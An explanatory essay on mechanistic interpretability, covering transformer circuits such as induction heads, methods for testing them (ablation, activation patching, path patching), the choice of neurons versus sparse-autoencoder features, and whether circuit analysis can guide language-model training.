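# Can Circuit Analysis Guide the Training of Large Neural Networks?

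## What a circuit is and what a training decision needs from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of short units, called tokens, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its behaviour comes from its weights, often billions of numbers, which training adjusts step by step to improve the predictions. Developers choose the data and the objective, but not what the weights end up computing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find this out by identifying the parts of a network that cause a given behaviour and describing how they work together. They call such a description a circuit.

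Most circuits so far explain models that already exist. A more ambitious use would be to study circuits while a model is still in training, to help decide what it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by 29 researchers, defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behaviour, control it more precisely, or design a better one. One of the strongest statements of that hope is *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay published in February 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire wants to steer what a model learns from each piece of data, and says its techniques can already rewire small circuits. But designing circuits requires understanding them first, which the essay concedes the field is "only beginning to succeed at".

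### The transformer as a graph of parts

Today's language models are mostly transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head takes information from the vectors at earlier tokens and adds it to the vector at the current one. The MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result back to that vector.

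Both kinds of part add to the vector and leave what was there in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. After two layers, leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector at a given position is

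x + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where x is the token's starting vector, a₁ and a₂ are what the attention heads of each layer added, and m₁ and m₂ are what the MLP blocks added. At the top of the stack a final matrix turns the total into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Because the total is a plain sum, a head in layer 10 can use what a head in layer 2 wrote without anything in between having to pass it on. The model can therefore be treated as a graph, with its parts as nodes and a connection from each part to every later part that can read its output. This graph has a great many connections, but there is some reason to hope that only a few matter for any one behaviour. The stream in a large model can be tens of thousands of numbers wide, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of it, so two heads can share the stream and barely affect each other.

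A network's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, while its activations, the values that each part produces on a particular input, change with every prompt. Circuit researchers mostly experiment on activations, but training changes weights. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in using circuits for training.

### The induction circuit

A circuit is a small set of a model's parts, with the connections between them, that researchers claim causes a particular behaviour. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences. Given the tokens A B C A B, where the letters can stand for any tokens, the model should predict C, because C came after B the last time.

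Two attention heads produce this. The first, in an early layer, copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the vector at C then contains information about B as well as C. The second, called the induction head, is in a later layer. An attention head computes a "query" at the current position and a "key" at each earlier one, and it draws most heavily on the positions whose keys best match the query. At the final B, the induction head's query matches any position whose vector indicates that the preceding token was B. The vector at C does this, so the head copies C forward and raises C's score as the next token.

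A single layer could not do this. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the last token of the prompt and the token the head must copy start out with no information in common, so an earlier layer has to add shared information.

Elhage and colleagues found the pair in two-layer models with no MLP blocks. The heads still attended to the right places when given random tokens repeated several times, so the circuit carries out a general rule and does not depend on knowing which words tend to go together. Reading a mechanism off the weights is much harder in bigger models, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by a test on repeated random tokens. To pass, a head has to attend to the token that followed the current one last time and raise that token's score. A head in a large model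 can pass by a more elaborate route than the two steps above. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but the core principle stays the same.

### Testing the claim

To show that the two heads cause the prediction, researchers have to intervene on them. The basic experiment is ablation, which replaces a part's activation with zeros, its average, or its value from another prompt to see how the output changes. Doing this for every part and connection of a large model takes a long time, so researchers often use attribution instead. Attribution quickly estimates the effect of the replacement, usually from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in each activation.

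If the model can no longer predict C after the two heads are ablated, the heads are necessary for the behaviour. The test for sufficiency keeps the heads' activations and replaces everything outside them. If the model still predicts C, the heads are sufficient. They are specific to the behaviour if ablating them damages other behaviours much less. For example, removing an induction circuit should hurt the completion of repeated sequences far more than it hurts the recall of capital cities.

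The evidence for necessity is good. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero in three language models and tested them on a synthetic sequence task. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. As a control, zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads hardly changed accuracy. The model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but stayed above chance, so something else in it was contributing.

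Circuits typically leave some of a model's behaviour unexplained. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit explains 60 to 80 percent of behavioural variance in practice, and add that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Specificity looks even weaker for induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that the heads that do literal copying also take part in more abstract kinds of pattern completion. This supported their larger hypothesis that induction heads produce most in-context learning (the way a model's predictions improve as a prompt gets longer), but it is a problem for anyone who wants to alter only the copying. Even after studying 34 transformers and running more than 50,000 head ablations, the team rated its evidence for the hypothesis as causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones.

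### What a circuit might decide

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it behaves, through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Goodfire expects most of the early benefit of its approach to come in post-training, because by then the model already has most of the internal structure that the tools work on.

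Circuit findings could inform several training choices. One is which weights to update. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method called "locate-then-update", which finds the circuit for a task, freezes everything outside it, and fine-tunes the rest to teach the new task without damaging old ones. Another choice is which data to remove or repeat, if developers can trace a circuit back to the examples that produced it. A third is what to reward. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, can supply a score so that the reward depends on the model's activations as well as its output. Developers can also suppress particular internal directions during training so that the model does not learn to rely on the concepts they represent.

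Rewarding a model with a probe and suppressing a direction both require a feature, which is a direction in the activations that stands for a concept, but not a circuit. They can work without any account of which parts of the model produce the feature or what later parts do with it. If such a method succeeds, it shows that interpretability can guide training, but not that circuits can. People who are enthusiastic about the first claim are often too quick to extend that enthusiasm to the second.

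The data question has the most direct evidence about a circuit's parts, which comes from studies of induction heads. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training example contributed to the formation of these heads in models of 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of open models with published training data. Retraining the models without the most influential examples, at most 10 percent of the total, delayed the heads or held them back. Repeating those examples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had no such effect. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, sped up or delayed the formation of the induction circuit in a 3-million-parameter model by giving chosen tokens more or less weight.

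These experiments intervened on training with a proper control, and they show that knowledge of a model's internal parts can be used to identify data that matters. However, they changed only pretraining, in models far smaller than any a company would deploy. In the Pythia runs, the choice of which examples to drop or repeat changed how quickly the mechanism formed, but the heads ended up about equally strong in every case. A developer who wanted to prevent a behaviour would therefore need to do more than change the data in this way.

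### Five requirements

An explanation after the fact only has to account for one fixed model. Two attention heads and a careful ablation can explain why a model predicted C on certain prompts, even if another model does the same task differently. A training decision, however, relies on a prediction about a model that does not exist yet. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers should study how training produces behaviour, ranks three abilities by difficulty: predicting what a training run will produce, intervening when it goes wrong, and designing a run to produce the properties one wants. Circuit-guided training aims at the second and third, and a circuit must meet five requirements to support it.

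To guide training, a circuit has to be specific to the task being trained. Suppose one component handles both sports and geography, an example from Chen and colleagues' work on fine-tuning. Training on the two subjects pulls the component's weights in different directions, so neither task gets the values that suit it best. Updating the component to improve performance on sports will probably make performance on geography worse.

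The circuit also has to recur across inputs and training runs. Biderman and colleagues complain that most circuit analysis looks at a single model, often at a single point in its training. What recurs seems to depend on the level of detail. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites studies in which similar circuits, including induction heads, appear across models and model sizes. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which the general mechanism stays the same while the particular neurons change during training, and work in which the layers of the responsible heads vary with the random seed. An engineer who has to list the weights to freeze needs these particulars, though a scientist may need only the general mechanism.

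A training decision also requires predicting what will happen when many weights change together over many steps. Ablation shows only what happens when a part is removed from the finished model. Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism with solid causal evidence does not automatically give control over the behaviour. One reason they mention is the "hydra effect", in which other parts of a network compensate for a damaged one.

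A circuit must also stay valid as training changes the model it describes. Chen and colleagues tracked circuits while fine-tuning two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The circuits shifted, much more in the attention parts than in the MLP parts, even on a task that the model already did well at the start. Freezing everything outside the original circuit can therefore freeze parts that the model would have come to use. Goodfire considers this drift perhaps the hardest problem its programme faces, because tools fitted to the model at one moment become outdated as it learns.

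Finally, using the circuit has to work better than simpler methods that need no interpretability, because finding a circuit takes computing time and skilled labour. A developer could instead filter the data by its text, fine-tune all the weights, or update a random selection of them. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, updating only the 800 components in the circuit gave better accuracy than updating everything, but updating 800 components picked at random did about as well. A comparison with full fine-tuning alone would have made circuit analysis look successful.

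## Choosing the parts: attention heads, neurons or learned features

Before looking for a circuit, an analyst has to decide what counts as a part. This choice determines how many parts there are to test and how easy the result is to interpret. With some choices, the circuit also describes an approximation of the model instead of the model itself.

### Attention heads and MLP blocks

The coarsest option is to treat each attention head and each whole MLP block as one component. A small language model has a few hundred components at most and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a thousand, so an analyst can ablate each one in turn and measure the effect directly, without a second model.

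Each attention head or MLP block has many functions. Induction heads do more than literal copying, and an MLP block contributes to nearly everything the model does. A single function can also be spread across several heads. When Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the attention weights of a small model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, they found that this was typical, even for attention to the previous token, which is the first step of the induction circuit. Training only the heads in a circuit may therefore alter unrelated behaviour and miss part of the target behaviour.

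### Neurons and superposition

A finer option is to look inside the MLP blocks. A block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the block's neurons. The block's output is then

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and wᵢ, which is part of the weights, is the vector that this neuron adds to the residual stream. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 442,368 neurons in 36 layers, by the count of *Neuron Persona Library*, an online catalogue of what the model does when each one is pushed up or down.

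For years most researchers thought that individual neurons were not worth studying because so many seemed polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a small example in which two neurons represent five concepts. Neuron A at 0.5 with neuron B at 0 means "dog", for instance, and A at 1 with B at 0.5 means "apple". These patterns can interfere with each other, since "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". A network can tolerate this interference if few concepts are active at once, but anyone who examines one neuron at a time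 will see it respond to unrelated concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders and their faults

If concepts are patterns across neurons, an analyst needs a way to recover the patterns. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on the first one's activations. It turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature activations f, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

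f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction that stands for one feature, so x̂ is a sum of the few directions whose features are active. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises feature activity, and λ sets the balance between them. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations. A transcoder has a similar design but learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, and a cross-layer transcoder writes to several later layers.

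SAE features are often easy to label because the texts that activate a feature usually have something obvious in common. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term trains the SAE to match the model's activations. The sparsity term is a proxy for interpretability, and optimizing it too strongly causes several known faults in SAEs.

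SAEs reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly, and what they miss can matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an SAE with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as it had after 10 percent of its pretraining compute. Analysts who build circuits from SAE features often add a node for whatever the SAE missed, but nobody knows how to interpret that node.

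Features can also split, so an SAE may have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, even if the model uses that general category. A related fault is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some of the cases it should cover. Suppose the model represents both "city" and "Dallas" whenever it reads the word Dallas. One SAE feature for the combination incurs a lower penalty than two separate features, so the SAE learns the combination and its "city" feature does not activate on Dallas. A developer who suppressed the "city" feature during training would unknowingly miss that case.

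The features an SAE learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. With 131,000 features on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds, and TopK SAEs were less stable than those trained with the sparsity penalty. But Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable features have little individual effect, and many of them divide up the same small subspace differently from run to run. For those that do, the subspace is a safer target than any single feature.

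Failures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are harder to dismiss when the true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied four SAE designs to synthetic data built from known features. Three explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features. On activations from real language models, baselines with parts frozen at or near random values matched fully trained SAEs on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) likewise reports near-perfect reconstruction in 200 synthetic runs, none of which recovered the full set of features. Good scores on the usual benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the parts the model computes with.

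### The return to neurons

During 2026 several groups returned to neurons and found them much more usable than researchers had assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model has to prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". For each of four sentence templates, the team ranked the neurons or features by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the highest-ranked ones and set the rest to their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs.

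About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. SAE circuits needed a similar number of features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used the block's output, m, which mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Using the activations h instead made circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better attribution method closed the remaining gap.

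The circuit is less compact once connections are included. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80 percent faithfulness. In a separate example, where the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they used attribution to identify 257 neurons. They chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, strengthening or weakening the group changed the model's top answer as expected. They concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

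Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped find the early examples of superposition in image models, made the boldest case for neurons. In an informal essay from October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that the field had misread those examples. In Cammarata's view, a neuron takes on related functions as it develops, so the result looks arbitrary to someone who sees only the end points. One neuron started by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually also detected "do it yourself", which does not contain the string "iy".

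A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two figures come from different models and tests, and Cammarata says the newer one depends on how weak an activation still counts and how broadly a job is defined.

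In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper from Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran more systematic tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides each MLP block into many small "experts" and sends each token to only a few of them. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those experts raised the model's loss, the error in its predictions, by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one dominant role.

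The team also tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict what the neurons do. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from the description, which undid 73 percent of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

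Other models appear less sparse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The Goodfire experiment also left one component untouched, a "shared expert" that processes every token. Counting that expert raises the share of active neurons the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from 7.8 percent to about 18 percent.

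A circuit of 200 neurons is compatible with a requirement of 286,000 because the smaller set has much less to preserve. Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the contrast between singular and plural verb forms on simple sentences, whereas keeping the loss low means preserving everything the model predicts about ordinary text. A developer deciding whether a training change is safe has to consider the model's other predictions as well as the verb contrast, and the small circuit covers only the verb contrast.

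Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied polysemanticity by looking at what a neuron adds to the residual stream as well as what makes it fire. They read these additions with the J-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe as a way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model.

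One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B shows why it helps to look at a neuron's effects as well as its inputs. It fires on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name.

This makes the neuron easier to understand, but not a good target for training. Shrinking the neuron's output vector to weaken the model's knowledge of the password cracker would also weaken the model's answer about the Gospel. A neuron with one clear meaning can still contribute to several unrelated behaviours, so an interpretable neuron is not necessarily specific enough to target in training.

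### What remains disputed

Facts are still spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. An analyst can therefore read how the model recalls the fact, but a developer cannot expect to remove it by changing one or two neurons. A further question is whether the model uses the same neurons to recall the fact when the prompt changes. Shone and Dunlap also compare neurons before and after fine-tuning in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

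Researchers also disagree about whether and where superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that compression is much more necessary in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, neurons may be good parts for a circuit even though directions in the residual stream, which probes read, still overlap with one another.

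Neurons exist only inside MLP blocks, so a neuron circuit also needs some other way to represent how attention moves information between tokens. The neurons' apparent cleanness may also partly reflect the choice of model. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before the neurons receive them. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. The group has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, and it has only announced a test of Cammarata's 90 percent figure.

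### Taking the weights apart

Bushnaq and colleagues decompose the weights, which avoids choosing between the architecture's own units and features learned from activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece responds to one input direction, v, and writes along one output direction, u. An extra term holds any remainder, so the pieces and this term add up to exactly W. Another network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token. Training reduces the number of pieces needed while requiring the model's output to be preserved when the other pieces are fully or partially removed in any combination, including combinations chosen to disrupt the output as much as possible.

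That last requirement guards against a weakness in ordinary ablation. If two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, removing both leaves the prediction unchanged. Both then look unnecessary, even though removing either one alone would change it.

The team applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, 28 components and 12,288 neurons. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces, covering both attention and the MLP blocks, and an average of 205 mattered at any one token. When the team removed the pieces that the method marked as unnecessary, the model performed as it had after 8 to 27 percent of its pretraining, depending on how they removed them. That compares well with the 10 percent for a single layer of GPT-4, though the two models are too different for a close comparison. The decomposition also had a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy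 than transcoders, but this advantage disappeared when all the methods used the same training objectives.

These pieces appeal to anyone who wants to guide training because they are made of weights instead of activations. The team used them to hand-edit the part of the model involved in predicting emotions, and the results were predictable. However, the model is more than a hundred times smaller than the 8-billion-parameter models in the neuron studies, and a longer adversarial search still found removals that wrecked its predictions.

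### Building models to be interpretable

Developers could also train a model so that its parts are easier to separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by setting all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. The team trained the models on Python code and looked for the circuits that performed 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

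The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models with the same pretraining loss. The one for quotation marks had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Another circuit, which tracks how deeply a Python list is nested, averages a signal from opening brackets over the whole context. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average, so the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. This is unusually good evidence that researchers can use a circuit to predict behaviour on new inputs, but it does not show what further training would do.

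Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider such models unlikely ever to match frontier models. They also tried training sparse models alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. Changing the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model then changed the dense model's answer as intended, but the team calls these results preliminary.

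Another approach, which takes far fewer resources, adds interpretable concepts to a fairly ordinary transformer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. The team built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens with them, and inserted a module between the transformer and its final output matrix to represent them. A separate channel carries information that the library does not cover. The module accounts for 4 percent of the model's parameters.

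Madsen and colleagues compared training runs with and without the module over a thousandfold range of compute and found a small penalty that stayed fixed as compute increased. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times more compute. Those models differ from it in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the penalty for interpretability than the paired runs are.

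Steerling has much less overhead but provides a different kind of understanding. The module gives an exact account of how concepts and the leftover channel contribute to the choice of the next token, and developers can control the model through its features by strengthening or suppressing a concept directly. But the layers that compute the concepts are still a transformer with billions of parameters, and finding a circuit in them would require the same choice of parts as in any other model.

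## Measuring what a part does by replacing its activation

After choosing the parts, an analyst must find out which ones matter for a behaviour. The main tool is activation patching, which copies a part's activation from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output. The same part can get very different scores depending on what the analyst copies, from which prompt and in which direction.

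### One intervention, step by step

The most studied example is the indirect-object task, from Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2022 work on GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". The circuit they found for this task has 26 attention heads. Roughly, some heads detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

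Patching uses two prompts. The clean prompt is the one above, and the corrupted prompt changes one thing, for example by having Mary give the drink, so that the right answer becomes "John". The analyst also needs a measure of the output, usually the logit difference, which here is Mary's logit minus John's. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it converts the scores to probabilities.

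Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The analyst runs the clean prompt and saves the activation of one head. They then run the corrupted prompt, overwrite that head's activation with the saved one, and let the rest of the model carry on as usual. If the logit difference is now 2, the normalised recovery is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75

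This one activation closes three quarters of the gap between the two prompts' scores. The analyst repeats the procedure for every part and averages the results over many pairs of prompts. Barez and colleagues warn that the ratio becomes unstable when the two prompts give nearly the same score, and that it can go above 1 or below 0.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures because parts that raise both names' logits equally don't affect it. It also suits the residual stream, where each part adds its own contribution. Probabilities distort these contributions because adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. However, the logit difference also rises if a patch merely lowers John's logit, so the two logits are worth checking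 separately.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the experiment can find. Swapping the giver tests how the model tracks which name is repeated. A part that detects that some name should come next does the same thing on both prompts, so patching it has no effect, even if the model depends on it heavily. Changing all the names to three different ones exposes more of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when searching for a circuit and varied ones when confirming it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing words over an older method that added random noise to the prompt's embeddings, because the input remains an ordinary sentence.

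### Two directions, two answers

Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one, as above, is called denoising, and it tests whether a part is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse is noising, which puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the part is necessary. The effect of replacing a set of parts S is

M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S replaced))

where f(x) is the model's output on prompt x and M is the measure, such as the logit difference.

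Noising and denoising can give opposite results. Suppose the output is max(a, b), and both a and b are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising either part alone, by replacing its value in the clean run with its corrupted value, leaves the output at 1. An analyst who tested one part at a time this way would conclude that neither mattered, even though noising both takes the output to 0. Denoising either part alone, by restoring its clean value in the corrupted run, brings the output back to 1, so both seem to matter. If the output were min(a, b) instead, noising either part alone would take the output to 0, while denoising either alone would leave it at 0.

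Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that a part's noising score equals its denoising score plus an interaction term, which measures how much the part's effect depends on the rest of the model. The term is −1 in the max example and +1 in the min example. It tends to be small when the two prompts are very similar. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the prompts differ by one word, noising and denoising ranked the attention heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. On the indirect-object task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used different names. With different names in GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15, so which heads rank as most important there depends as much on the direction of patching as on the model.

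### Following a path

Patching a head changes the input to every later part that reads from it, so the result does not show which route the effect took. Path patching replaces the head's activation only where one chosen later part reads it. Suppose heads A and B both affect the output. A might act only through B, or it might act on the output directly while B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Ordinary patching cannot distinguish these cases. Patching only the direct path from A to the output can, because it changes the output in the second case but not in the first.

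The same method can test the account of the induction circuit. If the early head matters because it supplies the induction head's keys, then replacing its activation only where the induction head computes those keys should be enough to break the prediction. Because a model has far more paths than parts, analysts tend to start with whole layers, then move to single parts and then to paths, often using attribution to save time.

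### What to put in the part's place

Ablation needs no second prompt if the replacement is a constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several replacements, including the four below, which measure different things.

| Method | Replacement | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the part writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The part's average over a set of prompts | How much does the model use the way this part varies around its average? |
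| Resample ablation | The part's value on another prompt | How much does the model use what the part computed for this prompt in particular? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that gives the lowest loss | How much damage remains with the best possible constant? |

If a part always outputs 5, zero ablation replaces that 5 with 0 and may have a large effect, while mean ablation replaces it with 5 and has none. Both results are correct, because the model needs the 5, but the part's output carries no information about the prompt and a fixed number could replace it. The zero ablation result is useful for deciding whether to delete the part, and the mean ablation result for understanding how the model chooses between Mary and John.

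Zero is a poor default for the second purpose. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. Setting a component to zero may give later parts inputs they never get in normal use, and they may fail for that reason alone. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tested both methods and had to keep more components under zero ablation to maintain good performance. The choice of method can even change which of two circuits looks better.

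*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts these methods on a single scale. It studies neurons that help four models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. Suppose such a neuron has activation 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. For the true statement, the scale assigns 1 to the normal value (4), 0 to the midpoint (3) and −1 to the opposite value (2). Setting the activation to the midpoint removes the distinction between true and false. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which is −3 on the scale. This is well past the value for "false", so it pushes the model towards the wrong answer instead of merely withholding information. Mean ablation lands near the midpoint on average but can miss it badly for individual pairs of statements. An analyst who doesn't check where an ablation falls on the scale therefore intervenes with a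 different strength on every prompt.

### When other parts compensate

The indirect-object circuit behaves much like the max example. Wang and colleagues found "backup" name movers, which contribute little until an analyst removes the main ones. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in GPT-2 small. Ablating the three main name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Ablating them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the damage from ablating each one individually.

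McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, had already shown that this kind of compensation, or self-repair, also occurs outside GPT-2. They replaced the output of whole layers in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP blocks that normally lower the score of the leading token also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the Chinchilla model compensated despite being trained without it.

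In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the correct token's score, with the drop in that score after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. They found repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

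Part of self-repair comes from how a transformer scales the residual stream. Before computing its final scores, it divides the stream by a measure of the stream's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so this step amplifies whatever remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30 percent of self-repair to this step, though they treat the figure as rough. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation shrank the stream on all the tokens they selected, and resample ablation shrank it on 91 percent of them. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the scaling factor fixed.

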